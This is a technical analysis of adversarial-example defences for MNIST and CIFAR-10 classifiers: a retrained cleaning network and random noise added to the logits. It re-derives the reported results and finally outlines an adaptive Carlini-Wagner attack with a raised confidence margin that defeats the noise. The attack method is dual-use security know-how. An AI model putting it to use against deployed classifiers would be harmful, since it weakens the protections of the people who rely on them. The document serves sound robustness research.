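where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the copy to clean, $D$ the cleaning network and $F$ the classifier's probabilities. The first term is small when the cleaned copy resembles the original. The second, the cross-entropy $H$, is small when the classifier gives the cleaned copy its true label $y$. The training data include clean images as well, so that the network learns to leave these alone. The classifier's own weights stay fixed.

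The table shows accuracy on MNIST after one round of training. The "old" adversarial examples target the original classifier, and the "new" ones target the classifier together with its cleaning network.

| Attack used in training | Clean images | Old adversarial examples | New adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.77% | 88.5% | 13.75% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.6% | 95.42% | 0.14% |

The cleaning network repaired most of the old examples, but an attacker who took the network into account could easily make new ones, with the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeding on almost every image.

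Nguyen and colleagues take the 95.42% as evidence that the Carlini-Wagner attack is very sensitive to the exact boundary, since a slightly different boundary defeated the old examples. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the cleaning network had trained on Carlini-Wagner examples made against the same classifier and so had learned to correct such images. Carlini and Wagner's 2016 transfer tests support the claim better, because their adversarial examples fooled a second network reliably only once $\kappa$ reached about 20.

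Repeating the training improved accuracy against FGSM. In each round, Nguyen and colleagues attacked the latest version of the defended classifier, added the new adversarial examples to those from earlier rounds and retrained the cleaning network. They also added another copy of the original training images each time to keep the growing number of adversarial examples from dominating the training set. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 0.72% to 13.70% after one round and 56.57% after five, while accuracy on clean images fell from 99.36% to 97.77%.

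The fifth round added less than four percentage points. The researchers stopped the experiments once a round took more than 24 hours, and on CIFAR-10 the method became too computationally demanding within two rounds.

Retraining helped only very slightly against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Nguyen and colleagues say this is because a low-distortion attack exposes only a small volume of the mislabelled region in each round. The adversarial examples lie just past the boundary, so the cleaning network learns to correct a thin layer of images there. The next attack stops just past the new boundary, and the defender has to retrain again. FGSM's examples lie further away and expose more of the region at once, so a few rounds of retraining help more.

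The explanation is plausible, but only a drawing and an informal observation support it. The paper gives no round-by-round accuracies for the cleaning network alone under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the mislabelled region shrinks in every round if each new cleaning network corrects everything the previous one corrected and something more. They do not show how fast it shrinks, and speed is the difficulty with a low-distortion attack.

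### The recipe and the argument for it

If a low-distortion attack depends on the exact boundary, a defender might hide the boundary instead of moving it. The noise-augmented classifier (NAC) does this by adding a random number to each logit on every run:

$$\tilde Z(x)_i = Z(x)_i + \eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

Each class gets its own $\eta_i$, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the class with the largest noisy logit $\tilde Z(x)_i$, so using the same draw for every class would have no effect. The classifier needs no further training, and the extra computation is negligible.

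The altered image from the earlier three-class example has logits of 3.1 for a 3, 3.3 for an 8 and 0.6 for a 5. Noise draws of −0.4, 0.6 and 1.1 change these to 2.7, 3.9 and 1.7, and the classifier labels the image an 8. Draws of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 instead give 3.6, 3.0 and 0.8, and it labels the same image a 3.

The case for NAC rests on four premises:

1. A low-distortion attack needs the exact position of the decision boundary, because it tries to go no further than necessary.
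2. Noise on the logits masks the boundary, so the attack works from incorrect logits and goes astray.
3. Noise this small rarely changes the label of an ordinary image, so the classifier keeps its accuracy on clean images.
4. An attacker cannot undo the masking by averaging the noisy logits over many runs.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that NAC should protect against low-distortion attacks. They expect it to give no protection against attacks such as FGSM, which make much larger changes. They deserve credit for this second prediction because it specifies in advance a test that the defence should fail.

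The first premise is true of the Carlini-Wagner attack at $\kappa = 0$, but not at high $\kappa$, which leaves a margin for error.

The second premise fits badly with the paper's attack model, in which the attacker has the classifier's weights. Such an attacker can compute the noiseless boundary directly, without averaging, so the fourth premise matters only for attackers who must work with the noisy outputs.

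*Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* warns that an adversary might recover the original logits by averaging outputs. Nguyen and colleagues, however, report that MNIST accuracy was still 82.07% when the attacker averaged 5,000 outputs at a time.

The third premise requires the noise to be small relative to the logits. In the ordinary MNIST network that Carlini and Wagner measured in 2016, the absolute values of an image's ten logits added up to 5.8 on average. The absolute values of ten noise draws with variance 1 add up to about 8 on average, so the noise would be larger than the logits on that network. Nguyen and colleagues do not report the size of their logits, but their classifier kept its accuracy, so on most images the true class must have led by several times the typical size of the noise. A defender who used the same variance on another network could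 get much worse results on clean images, or much less masking.

The paper gives theorems for the cleaning network but no comparable one for NAC. Its definition of robustness also assumes that a classifier either always mislabels a given input or never does, but a noisy classifier can mislabel it on one run and label it correctly on the next.

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish NAC from earlier random defences that choose among several classifiers, as the SpamAssassin experiment did with its 100 sets of weights. NAC needs only one classifier and adds noise only to its output. Later defences added noise to the input or the hidden layers instead.

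### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The table compares the classifiers with and without noise. Distortions are mean L2 distances.

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy without noise | Distortion | Accuracy with noise | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 99.45% | – | 99.36% | – |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 0.03% | 1.51 | 93.60% | 1.49 |
| MNIST, FGSM | 0.72% | 14.99 | 0.74% | 14.99 |
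| CIFAR-10, no attack | 84.59% | – | 84.67% | – |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 0.18 | 77.70% | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 4.21% | 10.03 | 4.19% | 10.04 |

The third premise holds for these two networks, since noise changed accuracy on clean images by less than 0.1 percentage points on each dataset. That is fewer than ten images if each test set has the usual 10,000.

Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the noise raised accuracy from near zero to within 5.8 points of clean accuracy on MNIST and 7.0 points on CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues write that the attack "completely fails" on MNIST, which slightly overstates a very large effect. The distortions hardly changed in size, so the noise made similar alterations much less effective rather than forcing the attack to make larger ones.

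The paper does not report $\kappa$. Its distortions without noise, 1.51 and 0.18, are close to the 1.36 and 0.17 that Carlini and Wagner obtained at $\kappa = 0$ with the easiest target, which suggests that Nguyen and colleagues used the default, $\kappa = 0$. If so, the 93.60% and 77.70% apply to an attack that stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary.

FGSM worked as well with noise as without it, as Nguyen and colleagues had predicted. However, the reported L2 distances are puzzling because they are much larger than the stated $\epsilon$ allows. Nguyen and colleagues give $\epsilon$ as 0.03 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10, on pixel values that span a range of 1. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.03 produces an L2 distance of 0.84, but the reported mean is 14.99. For CIFAR-10, the maximum possible distance is 0.55, but the reported distance is 10.03.

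The stated $\epsilon$ for MNIST is also hard to reconcile with the accuracy. Even the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average distance of 1.51, so FGSM could hardly have fooled the classifier on more than 99% of the images with distances of at most 0.84. The real $\epsilon$ was probably much larger. If the reported distance is correct, FGSM changed each pixel by about 0.54, more than half the full range, which might make some digits hard for a person to read.

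On CIFAR-10, one attack moved images by an L2 distance of 0.17 and the other by about 10. Neither test shows how much protection the noise gives at the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a network to turn ordinary images into adversarial ones. Its mean distortion was about 4.4 on MNIST and between 2.6 and 3.0 on CIFAR-10, and it reduced the accuracy of the undefended classifiers to at most 1.65% and 8.21%, respectively. Testing this attack against NAC would have filled part of the gap, but they did not report such a test.

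The results do not show why noise worked against the Carlini-Wagner attack but failed against FGSM. FGSM moves an image much further than the Carlini-Wagner attack, and can also push it much deeper into the wrong class. Nguyen and colleagues describe the difference in terms of distance. To separate the effects of distance and depth, they would have needed an attack that makes small changes but continues past the boundary, such as the Carlini-Wagner attack with a higher $\kappa$.

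### Cleaning and noise together

The cleaning network helped against FGSM and the logit noise helped against the Carlini-Wagner attack, so Nguyen and colleagues combined them. They added noise to the classifier's logits after each round of retraining and ran both attacks on the resulting classifier. All figures are for MNIST.

| Rounds of retraining | Carlini-Wagner | FGSM | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
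| None | 94.2% | 0.72% | 99.36% |
| One | 93.7% | 13.72% | 97.70% |
| Two | 84.7% | 24.28% | 97.73% |
| Three | 83.3% | 43.20% | 97.60% |
| Four | 79.0% | 53.17% | 97.64% |
| Five | 79.3% | 56.45% | 97.73% |

Accuracy under FGSM improved almost exactly as it had without noise. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the share of images that the classifier mislabelled rose from 5.8% to 20.7%, which the paper describes as a slight decrease in accuracy. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, so ordinary mistakes explain little of the change. Nguyen and colleagues give no cause, but the figures suggest that the two defences partly work against each other.

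An attacker can also choose between the attacks. The combined classifier's accuracy under FGSM is 56.45% after five rounds, so its accuracy against an attacker who can use either attack is at most that.

Before any retraining, the combined defence is the same as NAC, yet its accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack is 94.2% here and 93.60% in the main comparison. The difference is small compared with the effect of the noise, but it shows that results can vary by at least half a percentage point between runs. The paper reports no averages over several runs.

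These figures come from the January 2018 revision of the 2017 preprint. Nguyen and colleagues presented the work in October 2018 at GameSec, a conference on game theory and security. Their conference abstract describes the noise as a way to "randomly shift the classifier boundary at runtime" and reports tests on the same two datasets, but gives no accuracy figures.

The preprint dates from an early stage of research on adversarial examples, when Nguyen and colleagues could fairly call the Carlini-Wagner attack one of the best available. They tested NAC only against that attack, its averaging variant and FGSM, and not against PGD, which Mądry and colleagues had described in 2017.

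## What logit noise changes and why the attack failed

Nguyen and colleagues argue that noise on the logits hides the decision boundary, which misleads an attack that needs the exact boundary. The defence is simple enough that this claim can be checked by calculation. The calculations below are not in their paper, and any conclusion drawn from its reported accuracies is an inference.

### How often the noise changes the label

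Suppose that only two classes matter, the true one and the attacker's, and that the logit margin between them is $m$. Each logit receives noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier gives the attacker's label when $m + \eta_t - \eta_y$ is positive, where $\eta_t$ is the draw for the attacker's class and $\eta_y$ the draw for the true class. The difference between two independent Gaussian draws is also Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so

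$$P(\text{attacker's label}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below $z$.

| Logit margin $m$ | Attacker's label, $\sigma = 1$ | Attacker's label, $\sigma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 76% | 59% |
| 2 | 92% | 68% |
| 3 | 98% | 76% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 88% |

NAC uses $\sigma = 1$. At the boundary, the true label and the attacker's label are equally likely. At a margin of 3, where the attacker's label leads by 3 logits, the true label still appears on about one run in 60, and at a margin of 5 on about one in 5,000. The rates are symmetric, so at a margin of −3 the attacker's label appears on about one run in 60. The noise therefore matters only within a few logits of the boundary.

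How often the noise changes a label depends only on the ratio of $m$ to $\sigma$. A distilled network has much larger logits, so noise with $\sigma = 1$ would change almost none of its labels.

The formula gives the chance that the attacker's class beats the true class. A third class can beat both, but this is rare when its logit is well below the other two.

### The boundary does not move

A single draw of noise shifts the decision boundary. If the noise raises the true class's logit by 0.8 relative to that of the attacker's class, the network outputs the attacker's class only where its noiseless margin exceeds 0.8. But the next draw may shift the boundary the other way, and the most probable label for any image is the one that the noiseless network gives.

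Let $a$ be the class with the largest noiseless logit and $b$ any other class. With noise added, $a$ is still a more probable label than $b$. If $b$ wins for some set of draws, exchanging the draws of $a$ and $b$ makes $a$ win. Class $a$ then has the noisy logit $Z_a + \eta_b$, which is larger than the $Z_b + \eta_b$ with which $b$ won, so it beats every class that $b$ had beaten. It also beats $b$, which has dropped to $Z_b + \eta_a$. The swapped draws are as probable as the original ones because the two noise values come from the same distribution, so every set of draws that gives the label $b$ has an equally probable partner that gives the label $a$. Some sets of draws give the label $a$ both before and after the swap, so $a$ is strictly more probable.

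The altered image from the three-class example has logits of 3.1 for a 3, 3.3 for an 8 and 0.6 for a 5. With noise draws of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, the classifier labels it a 3. Swapping the first two draws gives noisy logits of 2.8, 3.8 and 0.8, and the label becomes an 8. Since the 8 leads the 3 by only 0.2 before noise, it beats the 3 on about 56% of runs.

A majority vote over enough runs would therefore reproduce the original network, with the boundary in the same place. Noise makes the label unreliable near that boundary, but an attacker does not have to find a new one. The proof requires only that each logit receive an independent draw from the same distribution, which need not be Gaussian.

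With a particular distribution, the Gumbel, the noisy classifier turns out to be a familiar object. A Gumbel draw falls below $u$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-u})$. To find how often class $i$ wins, one fixes its draw at $u$, multiplies by the chance that every other class stays below it, and adds up over all $u$:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \int e^{-u} \exp(-e^{-u}) \prod_{j \ne i} \exp\!\big(-e^{-(u + Z_i - Z_j)}\big)\, du = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{Z_j - Z_i}} = F(x)_i$$

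This is exactly the softmax probability, so adding Gumbel noise and taking the largest logit is the same as drawing a label at random from the network's probabilities. The unaltered image of a 3 would get the label 3 on 80% of runs, 8 on 18% and 5 on 2%. Making the Gumbel noise $T$ times as large is the same as drawing from a softmax with temperature $T$.

With Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 1$, NAC is nearly equivalent to drawing the label from a softmax with a temperature of about 0.8 instead of choosing the most probable class. The 8 would be chosen over the 3 on about 14% of runs. The noise seems to conceal nothing from an attacker who has the network's weights.

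### What noise is worth against the strongest attack

Suppose an attacker with a fixed distortion budget finds the change to each image that raises the margin $m$ the most. With two classes, the probability in the formula rises with $m$, so the same change is also the best one against the noisy classifier, and the attacker does not need a new method.

Take four images whose largest attainable margins are −20, −1, +1 and +20.

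| Largest margin the attacker can reach | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise, $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 100% | 100% |
| −1 | 100% | 76% |
| +1 | 0% | 24% |
| +20 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

The noise corrects the classification of the third image on 24% of runs and causes the second to be misclassified equally often. It cannot correct the classification of the fourth image, which the attacker can push far past the boundary.

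Noise raises accuracy when more images end up just past the boundary than just short of it. If the margins were −20, −1, −1 and +20, noise would reduce accuracy from 75% to 63%. With margins of −20, +1, +1 and +20, it would raise accuracy from 25% to 37%.

Even then, a defender could do better without randomness. Suppose one of the two images at +1 shows a 3 and the other an 8. Permanently adding 1.1 to the logit for a 3 lowers the first image's margin to −0.1, so the model classifies it correctly on every run. The model still misclassifies the 8, but accuracy is now 50% instead of 37%. If both images showed a 3, the same offset would correct both and raise accuracy to 75%.

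On an undefended network with an ordinary budget, few images end up near the boundary. In the earlier straight-line example, an L2 budget of 0.5 takes the image to a margin of 3.5, where noise would restore the correct label in only 0.7% of runs.

### When choosing at random does help

These examples follow from a more general result in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023). The paper treats a random classifier as a random choice among fixed ones and analyses when it beats the best of them. It assumes a white-box attacker and measures adversarial risk, the average error rate under the strongest attack within a budget.

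Their answer uses the matching penny gap, named after a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. For a given image, the attacker may be able to fool some of the fixed classifiers, perhaps with a different change for each. The gap is the probability of picking one of these classifiers at random, minus the probability of picking one that is fooled by the attacker's best single change. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that the random classifier's risk equals the average risk of the fixed classifiers minus the average gap. If the gap is zero, the random classifier cannot beat the best fixed one.

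Their most favourable example has a single image and infinitely many linear classifiers. Each classifier's boundary lies in a different direction from the image, at the greatest distance the attacker can move it. The attacker can fool any one classifier by moving the image towards its boundary, but no single change fools two. Each classifier used alone therefore has a risk of 1, while a random choice among all of them has a risk of 0.

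They also give an example at the other extreme, in which all the boundaries are parallel. A change that crosses the furthest boundary within reach also crosses all the nearer ones, so the gap is zero. The same reasoning applies to logit noise with two classes. Each draw is a fixed classifier that gives the attacker's label wherever the margin exceeds some threshold, and an image whose margin exceeds a high threshold also exceeds every lower one. The boundaries need not be parallel in the space of images, because the argument only requires the regions to be nested. Logit noise changes only how far the attacker must move, but randomness would have to change the direction to be useful.

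The result is stronger with two classes. For any random classifier, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct a deterministic one that does at least as well. It gives one label whenever the random classifier's probability of giving that label exceeds a suitable threshold. For NAC, this construction produces the original network with a fixed offset, as in the example of adding 1.1.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, work out the case of two fixed classifiers exactly. Let their adversarial risks be $r_1$ and $r_2$, and let $p$ be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same change. Choosing at random helps only if $p$ is larger than the difference between $r_1$ and $r_2$. The best choice is then a fair coin toss, with a risk of

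$$\tfrac{1}{2}(r_1 + r_2 - p)$$

With $r_1 = 0.5$, $r_2 = 0.6$ and $p = 0.3$, the risk is 0.4. With $p = 0.05$, the defender should use only the first classifier. Randomizing between two classifiers with equal risks can at best halve the risk. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that a large $p$ is hard to achieve in practice, because changes that fool one network tend to fool others. For two draws of logit noise in a two-class problem, $p$ is zero.

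The earlier paper *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It proves that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better. The setting is a two-class game in which the attacker is penalised for altering images. If the penalty grows with distance, the attacker's best response is to move each image within reach exactly onto the decision boundary and leave the others alone, much as the Carlini-Wagner attack does at $\kappa = 0$.

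Pinot and colleagues' mixture is very different from NAC, though. It combines the original classifier with a second one designed to label the attacked images correctly, so a change that works on one tends to fail on the other. In a drawing with a handful of points, eight attacks succeed against the original classifier, seven after adversarial training (training on attacked images), and 6.5 on average against a mixture. Pinot and colleagues mention that a classifier with injected noise is an infinite mixture of perturbed classifiers, but their proof concerns mixtures built in the way described here.

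They also tested such a mixture on CIFAR-10 and reported 55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. The attack was adaptive, since it averaged the two classifiers' losses, weighted by their exact probabilities. But Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that averaging weakened the attack, because the gradient of the averaged loss blends the directions that fool each network, and moving in the blended direction may fool neither within the budget. Their own attack takes the networks one at a time and keeps a new change only if it does not raise the average accuracy. Under this attack, the mixture did worse than the single adversarially trained network. Much of the mixture's reported benefit had come from a weak attack, even though that attack took several common precautions.

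With more than two classes, an attacker may be able to turn a 3 into an 8 or into a 5 but not make both classes score highly at once. Suppose one change gives the 8 a margin of 0.5 over the 3, another gives the 5 the same margin, and each leaves the third class far behind. With $\sigma = 1$, at least one of the changes succeeds on about 79% of noise draws, but each change alone succeeds on only 64%. The matching penny gap is about 15 percentage points, so the argument that logit noise can never help does not apply here.

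Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, construct several datasets on which randomness significantly lowers the best achievable risk, and identify three structural conditions that data must meet for randomness to help at all. Noise could therefore have some benefit on ten-class problems such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that the best random classifier has an adversarial risk no higher than that of the best deterministic one. This allows for a benefit but doesn't guarantee one, because a deterministic classifier is a special case of a random one. None of this theory explains NAC's 93.60% accuracy on MNIST, because it concerns the strongest possible attack and NAC faced a much weaker one.

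### The attacker's gradients survive

Nguyen and colleagues write that incorrect logits mislead the attack. The logits are indeed incorrect, but an attacker who uses gradients needs to know how the logits change with the image. Since the noise $\eta_i$ does not depend on the image,

$$\nabla_x \tilde Z(x)_i = \nabla_x \big(Z(x)_i + \eta_i\big) = \nabla_x Z(x)_i$$

Adding noise to the logits leaves each logit's gradient exactly the same on every run, however large the noise is. Noise added earlier in the network changes the gradients because it passes through later layers.

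Until the Carlini-Wagner objective reaches its floor of $-\kappa$, its gradient is the gradient of the largest non-target logit minus the gradient of the target logit. Logit noise can change this gradient only by changing which non-target logit is largest, or by making the objective reach its floor too early or too late.

Noise rarely changes the rival when one class is clearly ahead. On the altered image of the 3, the true class leads the 5 by 2.5, so noise with $\sigma = 1$ reverses their order on about 4% of runs. On the original image, the lead is 3.5 and the order reverses on fewer than 1% of runs. The attack would then push against the wrong class on a few steps out of a hundred, which should have little effect on an optimiser that averages its gradients.

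The floor is more vulnerable to noise because, at $\kappa = 0$, the objective switches off as soon as the target appears to lead. If the true margin is −1, the target appears to lead on 24% of runs, and the distance term alone then pulls the image back towards the original. If the true margin is +1, the objective stays on for 24% of runs and pushes the image further into the target class. The noise therefore barely changes the path to the boundary but corrupts the signal the attacker uses to decide when to stop.

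FGSM has no such signal, because it takes a single step of fixed size. For two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L = \big(1 - \tilde F_y\big)\big(\nabla_x Z_t - \nabla_x Z_y\big)$$

where $\tilde F_y$ is the noisy probability of the true class. The noise changes the positive number in front but not the sign of any entry, so FGSM produces exactly the same image with noise as without it. With ten classes, the noise slightly alters how much each wrong class contributes, which can flip a few signs.

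This fits FGSM's nearly identical results with and without noise. Those results also suggest that few of its images ended close to the boundary, where fresh noise would have returned some of them to the correct class. Nguyen and colleagues attribute FGSM's success to the size of its changes, but the calculation suggests that the attack succeeds because it has no stopping rule for the noise to disturb and its images land well past the boundary.

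### Why the Carlini-Wagner attack stopped short

If the Carlini-Wagner attack had worked properly, its images would have ended just past the boundary, where fresh noise produces the attacker's label half the time. Accuracy would then have been about half of clean accuracy, or 50% on MNIST and 42% on CIFAR-10. Actual accuracy was 93.60% on MNIST and 77.70% on CIFAR-10. Unpredictable labels on finished adversarial examples can therefore explain only part of the protection, and the rest must have arisen while the attack was running.

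The probability formula gives a rough estimate of the attacked images' final margins. On MNIST, noise alone left 99.36% of clean images correctly labelled, so the attack fooled the classifier on about 5.8% of those. Setting $\Phi(m/\sqrt{2})$ to 0.058 gives a margin of about −2.2. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives 8.2% and a margin of about −2.0. Both margins are negative, so the noiseless network would still have given the true class the higher logit.

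This assumes that all images have the same margin. Alternatively, about 12% of the MNIST images may have been on the boundary, and the rest so far short of it that noise almost never caused a misclassification. In either case, most of the attack's images cannot have reached the boundary.

The most likely reason the attack failed is that it keeps the smallest change that has ever succeeded. On a fixed network, success depends only on the image. If the attacker judges success from the output of a noisy run, an image still on the correct side of the boundary will sometimes appear to succeed by chance, and a long search gives this many opportunities to happen.

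| True margin | Noise gives the attacker's label on one run | At least once in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | nearly 100% |
| −2 | 7.9% | 99.97% |
| −3 | 1.7% | 82% |
| −4 | 0.23% | 21% |
| −5 | 0.02% | 2% |

An image at a margin of −3 therefore has an 82% chance of seeming to succeed at least once in 100 independent tries. It is also closer to the original than any image on the boundary, so the attack selects it over those images when it seems to succeed. That success depended on a lucky noise draw, so when the defender tests the chosen image with fresh noise, the classifier is right about 98% of the time.

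Noise also pushes the search for the constant $c$ toward values that are too small. In the straight-line example, $c = 0.02$ is too small and leaves the image at a margin of −0.5. With noise, such an image gets the attacker's label on 36% of runs, so the attacker soon records a success and tries an even smaller $c$ instead of a larger one.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes another case of an attack overfitting to particular random draws. The defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers had tested it with an attack optimised against a small, fixed set of random patterns. An attack optimised over the whole distribution of patterns defeated the defence.

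The lucky-draw explanation is still an inference, because Nguyen and colleagues do not say how their attack decided that an image had succeeded or how many iterations it ran. The size of the effect is also uncertain. With 1,000 independent tries, an image with a margin of −4 would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once by luck, so a long search could end with margins well below −2.2. The effect may have been smaller because a real search keeps moving the image and does not make all its tries at one margin.

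The reported distortions fit the explanation less well. Stopping short of the boundary should make the changes shorter, but the mean on MNIST fell only from 1.51 to 1.49. If a missing margin of 2.2 accounts for that difference of 0.02, the margin rises by about 110 per unit of distance, and a typical image would have started at a margin of about −166. That would require logits far larger than those of the ordinary MNIST network that Carlini and Wagner measured. Perhaps the noisy search also took less direct routes, which would lengthen the changes and hide most of the reduction. The paper's averages are too coarse to show whether this happened.

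### The averaging test

Nguyen and colleagues foresaw that an attacker might cancel the noise by averaging. They reran the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST using the average of $n$ noisy logit vectors for the same image. Accuracy was 95.14% with $n = 500$ and 82.07% with $n = 5{,}000$. They concluded that averaging makes the attack more effective, "but not by much".

The first of these figures is odd because it is higher than the 93.60% they reported without averaging. Chance may explain part of the difference, since two of their runs without averaging differed by 0.6 percentage points. But it is hard to see why removing most of the noise would not make the attack more successful.

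Averaging $n$ independent draws divides their standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so the noise in the margin has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$. The next table compares the accuracy expected from this with the accuracy reported. The expected figures are based on the generous assumption that each image succeeds by luck once in 1,000 tries, which puts it about three standard deviations short of the boundary.

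| Draws averaged | Noise left in the margin | Expected accuracy | Reported accuracy | Margin implied by the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.063 | about 55% | 95.14% | −2.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.020 | about 51% | 82.07% | −1.3 |

Lucky draws may explain the original result, but they cannot explain this one. With 500 draws, an image at a margin of −2.4 would appear to succeed only if the averaged noise were 38 times its standard deviation. With 5,000 draws and a margin of −1.3, it would have to be about 65 times its standard deviation. Neither would happen in practice.

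The distortions make the result harder to explain. With averaging, the mean distortion was 1.51 for both values of $n$, the same as for the attack on the classifier without noise. This would be expected if averaging had restored the original attack, whose images lie on the boundary. In that case, fresh noise should have given the wrong label about half the time.

Nguyen and colleagues report that averaging 5,000 samples made the attack only 1% slower. Running the whole network 5,000 times for every step would have made it thousands of times slower, so they probably computed the clean logits once per step, added 5,000 sets of random numbers to them and took the average. Drawing 50,000 random numbers takes little compute compared with running a network.

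If so, the attack program already had the clean logits. The attacker could have used them directly, since adding noise and then averaging it away could only return a slightly less accurate copy. A limit on queries, which Nguyen and colleagues suggest would make averaging harder, would not hinder such an attacker.

The program may have taken its gradients from the averaged logits but still used a single noisy output to decide whether an image had succeeded. Lucky draws would then still have misled the search. That could explain the result with 500 draws, but not the fall of 13 points between 500 and 5,000, since the test for success would have been equally noisy in both cases. A mistake in the program or too few attack iterations could also have contributed. The paper's description of the experiment does not explain its figures, so they are poor evidence that the noise resists averaging.

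## Adaptive attacks on logit noise

Nguyen and colleagues tested NAC against an attacker who knows about the noise by averaging the noisy logits. This changed the logits the attack uses, but their paper mentions no change to the attack's stopping condition. Incomplete tests of this kind are common. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from three major machine-learning conferences. Almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks, often reusing one that had beaten an earlier defence, but Tramèr and colleagues found stronger attacks on all thirteen.

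*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* treats the loss function as the core of an adaptive attack and says it should be consistent, meaning that a better loss value always makes for a stronger attack. The Carlini-Wagner objective with $\kappa = 0$ is not consistent against a noisy classifier. It stops improving at the decision boundary, where the classifier outputs the attacker's label on half of all runs, so even a perfect optimiser would return an image that fails half the time. A larger margin would raise the success rate to nearly 100%.

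No published attack on NAC seems to go beyond the averaging test. The attack described next is therefore derived theoretically, and the experimental evidence comes from related defences.

### An attack designed for the noise

An attacker who has the network's weights can proceed in four steps:

1. Leave out the noise and work with the clean logits $Z(x)$.
2. Set $\kappa$ to several times the standard deviation of the noise in the margin, which is $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4 for NAC.
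3. Run the Carlini-Wagner attack against every wrong class and keep the successful image closest to the original.
4. Compute that image's logits once, add thousands of fresh noise draws to them, and count how often the label is wrong.

This search never uses a noisy output, so lucky draws cannot affect it. The final count takes little compute, since each new draw requires only ten random numbers and the network does not have to run again.

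Suppose the true class of an image leads by 15 logits and the nearest boundary is at an L2 distance of 1.5. If the margin rises at a constant rate, it gains 10 logits per unit of distance, so a confidence of $\kappa$ adds $\kappa/10$ to the distortion. The table assumes two classes and $\sigma = 1$.

| κ | L2 distortion | Attacker's label on one run | Attacker's label on all of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
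| 0 | 1.5 | 50% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 76% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1.7 | 92% | 19% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 98.3% | 71% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 99.98% | 99.6% |

Moving the image by 2.0 instead of 1.5 turns a coin toss into near-certainty. In general, an attacker who wants to succeed with probability $p$ needs

$$\kappa = \sigma\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(p), \qquad d = d_0\left(1 + \frac{\kappa}{m_0}\right)$$

where $d_0$ is the distance to the boundary and $m_0$ the true class's lead on the original image.

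A defender might respond by increasing $\sigma$, but this also makes the labels of clean images less reliable. A clean image with a margin of $-m_0$ keeps its true label with probability $\Phi(m_0/\sigma\sqrt{2})$, and an attacked image with a margin of $+m_0$ gets the attacker's label with the same probability. If the margin changes linearly with distance, the attacked image reaches $+m_0$ at twice the distance to the boundary. The attacker can therefore make the wrong label as reliable as the true one was by doubling the distortion, whatever the value of $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 5$, the original image in the example keeps its true label on 98.3% of runs, and at a distance of 3.0 the attacker's label also appears on 98.3%.

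For the CIFAR-10 classifier that Nguyen and colleagues defended, the mean distortion without noise was 0.18. Twice that is 0.36, which is still below the usual budget of 0.5.

These calculations assume local linearity, with the margin rising at the same rate beyond the boundary as before it. Carlini and Wagner measured correlations only along the path from the original image to the adversarial example, so their measurements do not establish whether the linearity continues past that point.

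### The measured cost of a larger margin

Measurements of distortion at different values of $\kappa$ provide a test. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives mean L2 distortions for untargeted attacks, and its last column divides each increase in distortion by the increase in $\kappa$.

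| Dataset | κ | L2 distortion | Added distortion per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1.962 | – |
| MNIST | 20 | 2.472 | 0.051 |
| MNIST | 30 | 3.019 | 0.055 |
| MNIST | 40 | 3.590 | 0.057 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.274 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.712 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1.416 | 0.035 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 2.827 | 0.071 |

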